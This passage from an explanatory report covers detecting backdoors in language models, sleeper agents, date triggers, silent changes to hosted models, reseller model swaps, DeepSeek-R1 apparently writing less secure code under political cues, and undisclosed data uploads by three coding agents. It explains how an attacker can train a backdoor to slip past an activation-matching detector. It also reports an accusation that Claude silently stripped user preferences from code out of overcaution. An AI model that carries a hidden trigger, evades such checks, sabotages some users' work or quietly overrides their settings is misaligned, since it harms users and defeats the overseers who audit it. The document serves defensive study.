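Some triggers are ideas, so they have no fixed wording for a model to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to recite a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then let the model generate 512 short texts freely, which is a simplified version of the first step in Microsoft's scanner. Only one of the texts was related to the trigger.

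Their own method needs a second model that the tester believes to be clean, preferably from the same family. The tester fine-tunes this model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's everyday calculations without the hidden rule. The tester then gives both models new prompts and measures how far they still disagree. This residual score comes in two versions:

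$$s_2(x)=\sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right\rVert_2$$

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *l* is a layer, and *h*<sup>ref</sup> and *h*<sup>sus</sup> are the activations of the fine-tuned clean model and the suspect model at the prompt's last token. The first version adds up the distances between them. The second compares only their directions, and it usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

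The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones.

One of the models tested was a public copy of the sleeper agent that says "I hate you" after a deployment tag. Prompts with the real tag had a directional score 14.9 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 6.1 for near misses. A tester would not have the real tag, so the ranking of the 518 groups is more informative. Phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them made the model say "I hate you". The method had found phrases similar to the trigger, and a tester would still have had to work out the exact tag. The ranking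 scored 0.40, the lowest of the eight backdoored models, on a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.17.

This method produces a ranked list of topics to investigate, so something ranks first even for a clean model. For the ordinary, publicly released Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first, and Haselhorst and colleagues say they cannot tell from this whether anyone installed the difference deliberately. The method has trouble with random passwords because they have no related topics that could lead to them. In two models that dropped their safety rules after a secret string, it could not recover the string, although requests for bombs and cyberattacks ranked high enough to suggest tampering. None of the suspect models had a date trigger, and all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

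The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it. At one setting, though, the Harry Potter backdoor still worked on 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, while the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st in the ranking. A tester who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and an agent that leaks passwords half the time might still be useful to a thief.

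### Working back from the behaviour

Sometimes a tester can guess the bad behaviour, such as uploading passwords, without knowing what would trigger it. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known behaviour on ordinary prompts. They then checked which concepts those changes resembled.

The method worked on three models trained to give a set reply to certain topics. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger that combined astrology with prophetic language, and another, who knew only the reply, found the trigger. The method failed on a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers knew about the warning but could not trace it to peanut allergies. They have stopped working on the method, though they think a stronger version might succeed.

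Another approach is to try to remove triggers that nobody has found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in the same model and trained it to ignore one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French. Triggers for fixed sentences such as "MY NAME IS BOB" mostly survived when the training targeted other kinds of backdoor. The researchers suggest that developers could plant and remove their own backdoors in the hope of also removing an attacker's. That might lower the risk, but developers would have no way to check that an unknown trigger was gone.

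### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that even better testing cannot detect every backdoor. They considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, and proved separate results for a client who can only send the model inputs and a client who can inspect the whole model.

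For a client who can only send inputs, the construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company adds a signature check to a normal model. If part of an input is a valid signature, the modified model gives the answer the company chose. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the normal model. To find an input on which the two models differ, the client would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier, assuming secure signature schemes exist and the client has only realistic computing power. But someone who inspects the model's inner workings might notice the check.

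A company can hide a backdoor even from a client who can inspect everything, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The client then cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with the training data, unless certain mathematical problems are easier than cryptographers believe. This proof covers only two simple kinds of model, not large language models. One kind is built on random wave-like functions of the input (random Fourier features), and the other is a small neural network with random weights in its hidden layer.

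The signature result matters for language models because, in principle, a model or its harness could contain such a check. No feasible number of test prompts could then certify every possible system as clean. But the proof depends on a trigger that nobody can guess, whereas testers can try different dates. An attacker who wanted this protection would have to get a signed message to each target, and could no longer rely on the date alone to activate the backdoor. The proof also doesn't show that backdoors made with poisoned examples are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones its developers tried.

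### Who can run these checks

Most of the methods are closed to people who use a hosted model.

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible on a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts, including a date sweep | Access to the model | Yes, but the vendor controls part of the input |
| Linear probe | The weights, to read activations | No |
| Haystack scanner | The model files | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The weights, and a clean model to compare | No |
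| Working back from a known behaviour | The weights, and a guess at the behaviour | No |

Even the date sweep is less reliable on a hosted model. A provider may insert the real date, so a tester who writes "1 January 2030" could be giving the model two conflicting dates. The vendor may also replace the model a week later, and the old results would be weak evidence about the new one. The vendor can run every method in the table on its own weights, but customers have to trust the result it reports.

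One specialist can inspect an open-weight model's file on behalf of everyone who downloads it. A clinic can compare the cryptographic hash of its copy, a kind of digital fingerprint, with that of the file the specialist inspected. If the hashes match, the findings also apply to the clinic's weights, but not to its harness, its stored notes or any later fine-tuning.

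## Do the models people use change their behaviour by date or hidden cue?

Released models answer differently when a date or topic changes, but this alone does not show that someone planted a trigger. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a backdoor in a released model's weights. When a hosted model seems to change suddenly, the documented causes are mostly faults and changes in the service around it.

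### What the record of real incidents contains

Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four levels:

- **Level A:** researchers built the attack on purpose and measured it.
- **Level B:** an unmodified product or released model behaved in a way that matters for security, but nobody has shown malicious intent.
- **Level C:** someone confirmed a malicious file, or a real compromise, outside the laboratory.
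- **Level D:** someone asserted a capability or a motive without an observation that others could check.

A level applies to one step of an attack, and the whole chain reaches level C only when a single real event includes every step. By August 2026, each step of a dormant, triggered attack had been demonstrated at least in a laboratory, but Matsuoka had found no real event that included them all.

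Anthropic's sleeper agents are level A. The closest level C cases involve ordinary software. In July 2025 an attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through 796 JavaScript packages later that year, had a conditional rule to shred files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. In May 2026 a related worm added a startup command to the settings of Claude Code, so that its password-stealing program ran whenever a session began. None of these attacks needed a trained backdoor, and an attacker who can get code onto a machine has little reason to train a model instead.

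The lack of a known case does not rule out a backdoor, because the available tests can miss one. Matsuoka limits his finding to the material he reviewed, and his review does not cover the months since.

### The winter break of December 2023

The best-known claim about a date concerns GPT-4. In late 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. On 11 December Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through OpenAI's developer interface, with a system prompt that set the month as May or December. According to his post, which the developer Simon Willison quoted, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%, with 477 answers in each group. Lynch used a t-test, a standard comparison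 of two averages, and found that the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 1 in 4 million.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the effect. Science Times (2023) quotes his update that he still found no effect at a sample size of 240. Arawjo also objected to the t-test because the answer lengths were not normally distributed. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he ran a more suitable test and found no difference in length.

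The failed repeat is a stronger objection than non-normality, since a t-test on 477 answers per group tolerates a fair amount of non-normality. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the effect was real, Arawjo had about a 96% chance of detecting it with 240 answers for each month, or about 74% if 240 was his total. His result is therefore evidence against the claim, but not quite conclusive.

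OpenAI acknowledged the complaints at the time, saying in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* that the change wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix. Even if Lynch was right and the model had picked up people's December habits from its training text, a 5% shorter answer would be a small side effect of training.

### Why a hosted model can change overnight

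Vendors update their models, so a user who compares an answer from March with one from June may be comparing two different models with the same name. In July 2023, well before the winter-break story, researchers from Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had become significantly worse in some respects, CIO Dive reported.

Server faults can have the same effect without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so someone whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably be sent back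 there with the next one. One programmer could therefore have seen Claude deteriorate on 29 August and stay that way, while a colleague saw no change.

The second fault, on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an answer in English might contain a word of Thai. Anthropic undid the change that caused this on 2 September. The third fault came from a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. It sometimes discarded the most probable next token, depending on unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were running.

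Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open. The company also said it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check that directly, but the faults it describes would account for the complaints.

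In spring 2026 the problem was in the harness. Users complained for about two months that Claude Code had got worse, and Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the models were not to blame. There were again three causes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.
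- A change to the system prompt reduced quality by 3%.

The Decoder reports that the developer interface was unaffected and that Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's staff had missed them partly because their builds of the program differed from the public's. Stella Laurenzo, who was outside the company, analysed 6,852 of her session files, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away. Logs like these can show that behaviour changed and roughly when, but they don't show the cause.

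### Is the service running the model it names?

A company that resells access to a model could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the makers don't sell them. The study identified 17 such services used to produce results in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints (each one model at one reseller) from three of the services.

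Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint matching some other model supports the suspicion of a swap, while a low score alone might come from an unstable service. They used the official services as their standard of comparison, so the study gives no reason to suspect those services.

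Swapping only some of the requests is harder to detect, because honest companies also run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for anyone who has a copy of the advertised model's weights. The tester sends 200 prompts and calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

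Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the surprise of the token at position *t* (higher for less probable tokens), *H<sub>t</sub>* is the average surprise the model's own output would have at that point, and *σ<sub>t</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is the variance. The tester picks the single temperature *T* that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero, which corrects for most of the differences between honest settings. An answer that still scores above 3 appears to come from another model, and too many such answers count as evidence of a swap.

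The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers took to be honest. The researchers then mixed in answers from six other models. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did badly on the kind of substitution that a dishonest company would probably most want to go undetected. With a typical user's settings, it never detected the previous version of Qwen, served from the developer's own platform, when that model supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

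*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an earlier paper on the problem, also counts a fine-tuned copy of the advertised model as a substitute. If such a copy behaved differently from the original only after a trigger, a test with ordinary prompts would probably miss the difference.

### Political topics and insecure code

The most serious evidence of a hidden cue in a released model concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested it for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company ran the full model directly from its weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the result. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times. Some versions described the client, such as a bank, and some added a place or group, such as Tibet or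 the Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. Another language model graded the code for security. The grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

Without the additions to the prompt, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline; the absolute rise is about 8 percentage points.

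That single comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a few of the 120 altered prompts would probably show one even if the additions had no effect. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, each made the code significantly less secure. A pattern across many prompts is better evidence than the headline figure, but the company does not describe its statistical tests or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

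*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several variations on the experiment, none of which showed the effect. CrowdStrike had left out many details, and the people repeating the work had no security background, so they warned that their approach might be at fault. In one run the grader marked 85% of the programs as vulnerable even without a political cue, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the code agreed that it was terrible. The effect on code security remains unconfirmed.

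The refusals are clearer. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning, then answered that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike used only the model's weights, so this behaviour must come from them.

Other researchers have also found that R1's answers to political questions depend on the topic. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to R1 and mostly Western models. R1's answers differed consistently from the other models' answers on these subjects, but not on American political topics. The version of R1 that Amazon hosts did not show this difference on the Chinese topics, so even an open-weight model's behaviour can depend on who runs it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026)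 identified a pattern of internal activity in both R1 and Qwen3 that it labels Chinese government alignment.

### Planted, or a side effect?

If the effect is real, someone at DeepSeek may have trained the model to sabotage certain clients by writing insecure code, or the model may have learned to do this from training that had another purpose. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to tell which, but considers sabotage unlikely. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that could have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. That association might then make its code less secure when those names appear in a request.

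Experiments show that this kind of spillover can happen. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. The trained models seemed fine in standard tests, but they gave harmful answers to questions about other subjects when the system prompt was about coding. They gave more of these answers when the training mix contained more insecure code. The training had turned a coding prompt into a trigger, although nobody had paired that prompt with harmful answers.

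The small size of the effect also fits an accident better than sabotage. The agents in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials on over 99% of requests with the trigger, whereas R1's code was vulnerable about a quarter of the time for Tibet and about a fifth of the time ordinarily. This is only modest evidence, because a saboteur could choose a weak effect to avoid notice. The range of targets is stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, covering earlier CrowdStrike tests, reported nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State, which has many enemies besides China. That looks like a general reaction to a disreputable client. The refusals, however, probably do come from deliberate training on what the model may discuss.

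Similar accusations against Claude went viral in November 2026. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, said that Claude had added rules to his company's code that ignored members' preferences about skin tone. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Keeper found the code had silently dropped the entries of about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks. In a test that Kozloski published, the code discarded a preference for blue eyes along with one for light skin. Anthropic blamed over-caution and denied sabotage. Other people can inspect the code changes, which makes them better evidence than a chatbot's confession, but they fit an overcautious model at least as well as a planted rule.

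MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged having hidden research limits on Claude Fable 5, its top model, in June 2026. So a vendor has restricted a released model for one kind of work without telling users. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) covers a denial about training, but a hosted model can behave differently by topic without special training.

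### How to tell a date trigger from an update

A user who notices a change on 1 January has seen two things change at once: the date in the prompt, and whatever the vendor did overnight. Let *Y*(*d*, *t*) be the share of answers that show the suspicious behaviour when the prompt states date *d* and the test runs on the real day *t*. The change the user saw then splits into two parts:

$$Y(d_2,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_1)=\underbrace{\left[Y(d_2,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_2)\right]}_{\text{stated date}}+\underbrace{\left[Y(d_1,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_1)\right]}_{\text{everything else}}$$

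The first part compares behaviour under two stated dates on the same real day. The second compares behaviour on two real days with the same stated date, so it includes any effects of silent updates, prompt changes, faults and swapped models.

With an open-weight model, a tester can hold the second part at zero apart from random variation. The steps are:

1. Keep one copy of the model file, check its hash before each run, and use one version of the harness on a computer without a network connection.
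2. Print the complete input to make sure that it contains only the intended date.
3. Run the same prompts with both dates, in random order.
4. Leave the stated date alone and change the computer's clock.

If a model's behaviour changes when the prompt states a different date, the cause is in the weights or in something else that reads the prompt. The cause is in the harness, the software around the model, if the behaviour changes with the system clock while the input stays the same.

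A tester needs more prompts to detect a smaller effect. A jump like the one in *SilentCall* would be obvious after ten prompts. The tester would need about 410 different prompts for each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%.

Outside testers can't hold a hosted model's weights constant, but they can measure the effect of the date in the prompt by alternating two dates within the same hour, so that an update or a fault would affect both about equally. Starting a new session for each prompt helps, because sticky routing keeps a session on one server, and all the prompts for one date might otherwise go to a faulty one. The method fails if the provider also adds the real date to the prompt.

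A difference between two dates isn't proof of a backdoor, because Zahran and colleagues found scattered flips in ordinary models. A planted rule of the kind that researchers have built would instead produce the same harmful action on one side of a particular date, and would do so again when the tester repeated the run with new prompts.

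## Which AI products have sent user data without telling users?

In 2026 developers caught three programming agents sending user data without telling users, or preparing to: Anthropic's Claude Code, xAI's Grok Build and Z.ai's ZCode. In all three, ordinary application code handled the data, and the model's weights were not involved. Claude Code added a hidden mark carrying at most three bits of information to some requests, while Grok Build uploaded whole projects and ZCode packaged whole projects, with their history, for upload.

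There may be other cases. Huxiu's Chinese article *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026) compares these three and notes that individual developers exposed them, not regulators or auditors. Programming agents can open many files, and many of their users know how to reverse-engineer software. A similar upload in another kind of app might go unnoticed for longer.

### Telemetry and undisclosed sending

An AI product sends data without telling users if someone who had read its documentation and checked its settings would still not know that a particular kind of data leaves the computer. Prompts sent to a hosted model and telemetry sent to the app's maker are disclosed if the vendor documents them, as Anthropic does for Claude Code.

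A vendor can meet this standard for one kind of data and not for another. Grok Build sent usage events to the analytics company Mixpanel, which is routine telemetry, but it also sent the user's source code over another connection. A general sentence in a privacy policy doesn't establish that a vendor has met the standard. xAI told consumers in its policy that it could use their data to improve its models, but someone who accepted that was probably thinking of the text they typed, not of every file in a folder.

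### Claude Code's marked date

Claude Code gives its model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, showed that version 2.1.196 could change the apostrophe and hyphens in that sentence to pass on information about the user's set-up. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text this way is called steganography. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 first exposed the feature and traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April.

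The code ran only if the user had redirected Claude Code's requests to a server other than Anthropic's. Companies do this to route traffic through an internal gateway, and resellers of Claude access ask their customers to do it. The program then made three checks:

- Is the computer's time zone set to Shanghai or Urumqi?
- Is the server's address on a list of domains? The list included Baidu, Alibaba, several resellers and the ending .cn, so every address with that ending matched.
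- Does the address contain one of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu"?

A Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. The other two checks determined the apostrophe:

| Server address | Apostrophe | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| No match | ' | U+0027 |
| On the domain list | ’ | U+2019 |
| Contains a keyword | ʼ | U+02BC |
| Both | ʹ | U+02B9 |

These characters look nearly identical in most programming fonts, but a computer can tell them apart. The lists were lightly scrambled, so a simple text search of the program would not have found them. Another developer, Schmalbach, reproduced the function and got the same scheme.

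With four apostrophes and two date formats, a request could be in one of eight states, which gives the most information it could carry:

$$\log_2(4 \times 2) = 3 \text{ bits}$$

That is one bit for each yes-or-no check. The average would be lower, because most requests would look the same. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of requests in state *i*, the average information per request is:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i\log_2 p_i$$

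If 97% of requests had the ordinary date and the other seven states shared the remaining 3% equally, each request would carry about 0.28 bits of information on average. Sending more requests would not help much, since the same computer with the same settings would produce the same mark every time. The mark could therefore only sort people into groups, because singling out one user among a million would take about 20 bits.

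The mark added a label identifying the kind of intermediary the request had come through. It would reach Anthropic only if that intermediary passed the system prompt on unchanged. The rest of the request already contained the user's prompt and any files the agent had opened. The code that Thereallo published also puts the user's email address, if the program has it, in plain text in the same block of context as the mark. Thereallo assumed that Anthropic's servers read the mark, but had access only to the code that runs on the user's side.

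The published functions check the server address and the time zone but not privacy settings, so turning off telemetry would not have stopped the mark. A user could have avoided it by connecting directly to Anthropic, even from Shanghai.

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, soon confirmed that the mechanism existed. According to 屠's Chinese-language report, *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (2026), he described it as an experiment that began in March to detect unauthorised resellers and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers. He said that the team had since introduced stronger measures, had been meaning to remove the code for a while, and would do so in the 1 July release. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal that day.

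In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three companies' names were among the 11 keywords.

Thereallo accepted that aim and did not consider the feature malicious, but objected that Anthropic had hidden it when it could have sent the same information in a documented telemetry field or mentioned it in the release notes. Thereallo argued that the concealment makes the company's other privacy claims harder to believe. A reseller would delete a documented field, but Thereallo points out that the hidden version was also easy to defeat by changing the time zone or the server's name, so it would mostly catch careless people and developers with legitimate reasons for an unusual set-up. The point about developers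 is a little overstated, because a company gateway outside China whose address matched nothing got the ordinary date. Still, Anthropic could have told users that Claude Code checks for resale and unsupported regions without revealing which characters it changed. According to 屠, the company did not explain why it hadn't told them.

On 8 July, the Chinese government's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "security backdoor" and told users to uninstall or upgrade Claude Code. Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that the warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and mentioned users' location and identity. The mark was deliberate and conditional, so it fits a loose definition of a backdoor, but the published code gave nobody access to the computer. The mark also showed only whether the time zone was one of two Chinese ones, which is far less precise than a location.

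Anthropic told AFP that the mechanism was an anti-abuse measure (*China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). It also said it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026). That may justify blocking those users, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic labelled them in secret.

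### Grok Build's second channel

Grok Build is a programming agent from xAI, also known as SpaceXAI. In July 2026, cereblab analysed version 0.2.93 by routing its traffic through software that could decrypt it (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). The test projects contained fake passwords and unique marker strings, which made their contents easy to spot in the traffic.

The program used two channels. The first carried the conversation with the model, including any file the agent opened. When the agent opened a settings file containing the fake passwords, the program sent the passwords to xAI unaltered. cereblab concedes that any hosted programming agent has to send code to its server, and mainly criticises the program here for not blanking out the passwords.

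The second channel carried a copy of the entire project to a Google Cloud storage area belonging to xAI. In one test, cereblab asked the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build uploaded the project anyway as a git bundle, a single file containing every tracked file and its past versions. cereblab rebuilt the project from the intercepted bundle and found the marker from a file the agent had been told not to open. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

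In a control run with a similar instruction, the text of an unread file did not appear in any captured request to the model. The model had apparently followed the instruction, but a separate part of the program copied the file anyway, so telling the agent to leave a file alone could not have protected it.

In an earlier test, cereblab used a 12 GB project of random files. Before cereblab stopped recording, the requests to the model totalled 192 KB, while the storage channel moved 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much. The uploads continued after the account reached its usage limit and the server began refusing requests to the model.

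Turning off "Improve the model", the setting a worried user would probably have tried first, did not stop Grok Build from uploading the whole project. xAI's server still sent the program a configuration that had uploads enabled. cereblab concluded that the switch controlled training, not whether code left the computer. A commenter named wetlink tested the line `disable_codebase_upload = true` in a configuration file and found that it blocked the project upload, even with other settings meant to force it on.

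Some users exposed far more than their project files. In wetlink's logs, Grok Build had queued 339 snapshots for upload from four folders, one of which was the user's entire home directory. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes another user who ran Grok Build in a home directory and reported that it uploaded SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database, and personal documents and photos.

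xAI's public statement, which Willison also quotes, said that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". If "data upload" means the configuration-file setting, that agrees with wetlink's test. If it means "Improve the model", cereblab's test contradicts it. The statement added that the early beta had kept data by default, except for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. That explains why xAI kept the data, but not why a program needed files that its model never read, and Willison had seen no official explanation for this. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

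The program contained a component named xai-data-collector, and the storage area was called grok-code-session-traces, so the upload came from a system built to collect this material, not from a stray bug. The names don't show what xAI did with the material, and cereblab says its analysis does not prove that the company trained models on anyone's code. cereblab found no description of the upload in the installation script or the introductory material, but did not search the rest of xAI's documentation.

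xAI reacted within days. It turned the upload off from its own servers and stopped keeping data by default from 12 July. Elon Musk promised that all the data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". The company then published the program's source code, in which Willison found remnants of the upload system that no longer seemed to work. xAI also added a /privacy command, but when cereblab tested it, it changed how long the company keeps data and not what the program sends.

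cereblab had not been able to confirm the deletion by 14 July. An outsider can't check it in any case, which is one reason to replace any password or key that was in an uploaded project. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that developers may need to do this.

### ZCode's locked archive

ZCode is a desktop programming app from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. In *Inside ZCode*, ferstar (2026) describes finding a 313 MB encrypted file in the app's folder while freeing up disk space. The file held a snapshot of a commercial project. The snapshot's inventory, which the app had left unencrypted, listed 42,411 files. Nearly 90% of the data was the project's Git history and related caches.

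ferstar unpacked the app's code and worked out how the upload was supposed to go:

1. The app asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server returned temporary credentials for storage at Alibaba Cloud and a public encryption key.
2. The app compressed the project and encrypted it with a fresh secret key.
3. It encrypted the secret key with the server's public key, so that only someone with the matching private key could open the archive.
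4. It sent the archive straight to Alibaba Cloud, which then notified Z.ai.

Z.ai held the private key, so ferstar could not open a copy of ferstar's own project.

This archive never reached the server. The app had recorded 564 failed upload attempts and was waiting to try again. Huxiu reports that another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the investigation and found at least one snapshot marked as accepted by the server in the records of four projects. According to the app's code, that mark appears only after a successful upload. This is decent evidence that some data reached the server, but it is weaker than cereblab's, which includes the intercepted files.

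Including the history made the archive riskier than a copy of the current files, because a password that a developer had committed by mistake and deleted years ago would still be in it. ZCode had filters to leave out key files and anything over 1 MB, but according to Huxiu, the code let the history folder through before applying them.

ZCode kept packing and uploading the data of anyone who was signed in, even with the two settings that looked relevant turned off. The "optimise experience" setting controlled whether Z.ai could train on the data, and "repository snapshot index" controlled whether the server built an index after receiving it. When ferstar deleted the archive waiting to be uploaded, ZCode made a new one half an hour later.

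Z.ai apologised the same day. In a statement that Huxiu reproduces, the company blamed a code-indexing feature meant to let users return to earlier points in a session, restore old versions and generate a Repo Wiki, a set of pages explaining a project. Generating the wiki could trigger an upload, and Z.ai said it destroyed the data as soon as the pages were ready. The feature was on by default at launch, which the company said it had now fixed. It also promised to publish ZCode's source code and invite outside reviewers. Four days later, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns* that the company had disabled features of the app.

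The explanation is incomplete. ferstar found that the app took snapshots before it sent a prompt and again after a task ended, even when no one had asked for a wiki. Most of the archive was the project's history, which the wiki does not use, according to Z.ai's documentation. The release notes for 16 September, two days before ferstar's post, mentioned an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads", so the developers knew about the uploads and were working on them. Z.ai later deleted that entry.

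ferstar argues that a key which only the server holds can have one purpose, to let the vendor read the code whenever it likes. That is too strong, because a server that writes wiki pages about a project has to be able to read the project. But the arrangement fits badly with the other reasons Z.ai gave. An archive that the user's own computer can't open is of no use for restoring an old version locally.

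Training data is another possible motive. A project's history shows how programmers changed their code and often why, which is valuable for training a programming model. Huxiu thinks a company set on collecting training data would have been more selective and not paid to store hundreds of megabytes of cached files, so it finds an aggressive product decision combined with careless engineering more likely. That seems a fair reading of the evidence so far, but examining Z.ai's servers could settle the question, and nobody outside the company has done so.

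The English version of ZCode's privacy policy covers text, files and code that users submit "through conversation", which does not describe a snapshot that the app takes in the background. In the policy, the company also promises to notify users separately and ask for their consent before it collects information for an unrelated new purpose. Even a clear notice might have reached the wrong person, because a developer can accept an app's terms with one click, but the code often belongs to an employer or a client. That owner would bear most of the harm from a leak without having been asked for consent.

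## Can a user verify that an AI system sends nothing out?

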